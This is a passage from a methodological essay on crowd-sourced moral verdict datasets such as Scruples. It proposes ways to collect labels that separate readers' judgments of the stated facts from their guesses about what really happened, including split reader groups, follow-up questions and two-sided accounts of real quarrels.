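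Researchers could also let models ask for missing facts, but the usual tests discourage this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva included "no verdict" among their categories, but it didn't occur reliably when models had to pick a label. It came mainly from models that received the story with no instructions. A test that demands a verdict therefore shows little about whether a model would have noticed that facts were missing.

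### Collecting labels that separate facts from norms

The simplest way to get better labels is to give two random groups of readers the same posts with different instructions. This wouldn't have to cost much. One group treats the stated facts as complete, and the other judges what it thinks really happened. If the groups agree on a post, its ordinary verdict can be used as a judgment of either the story or the events. Any difference between them measures how much the verdict depends on inferred facts.

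With 20 readers per group and 500 posts, this would take 20,000 votes, about 3% of the number in Scruples. If readers voted independently, the average difference across those posts would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, even if every post divided opinion evenly. The margin for any single post would be about 31 points, so labeling each post reliably would take far more votes than finding out what verdicts generally measure.

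Readers might not follow the first instruction. An interviewer told most of the students who condemned Julie and Mark that no harm would occur, but they didn't believe it and kept their verdicts. So researchers should ask afterwards whether readers believed the stated facts, and report separately the verdicts of those who didn't.

A second improvement would let readers ask the poster one question before their final vote. A reader who asks whether this was the first yogurt is at least interested in the events, and the answer adds a fact the post left out. Researchers should save the reader's vote from before and after the answer, because the change shows how much that fact mattered. This would record what an INFO voter wants to know and still produce a verdict.

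The most informative labels would come from both people's accounts of the same real quarrel, which none of these projects collected. Researchers could recruit flatmates, couples or colleagues who had recently quarrelled, have each person write a post alone, and then ask both to agree on a list of facts. Random groups of readers would see the first account, the second, both, or the agreed list. Votes on the list would best reflect the readers' norms. Comparing them with votes on each account would show how far one-sided telling moves the verdict, and whether readers correct for it.

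The agreed list could still be wrong, or leave out something that embarrasses both people. Pairs who volunteer are probably on better terms than most forum posters are with the people they write about. Each would also know that the other was writing an account, which might make them more candid than a poster whose roommate will never see the thread.
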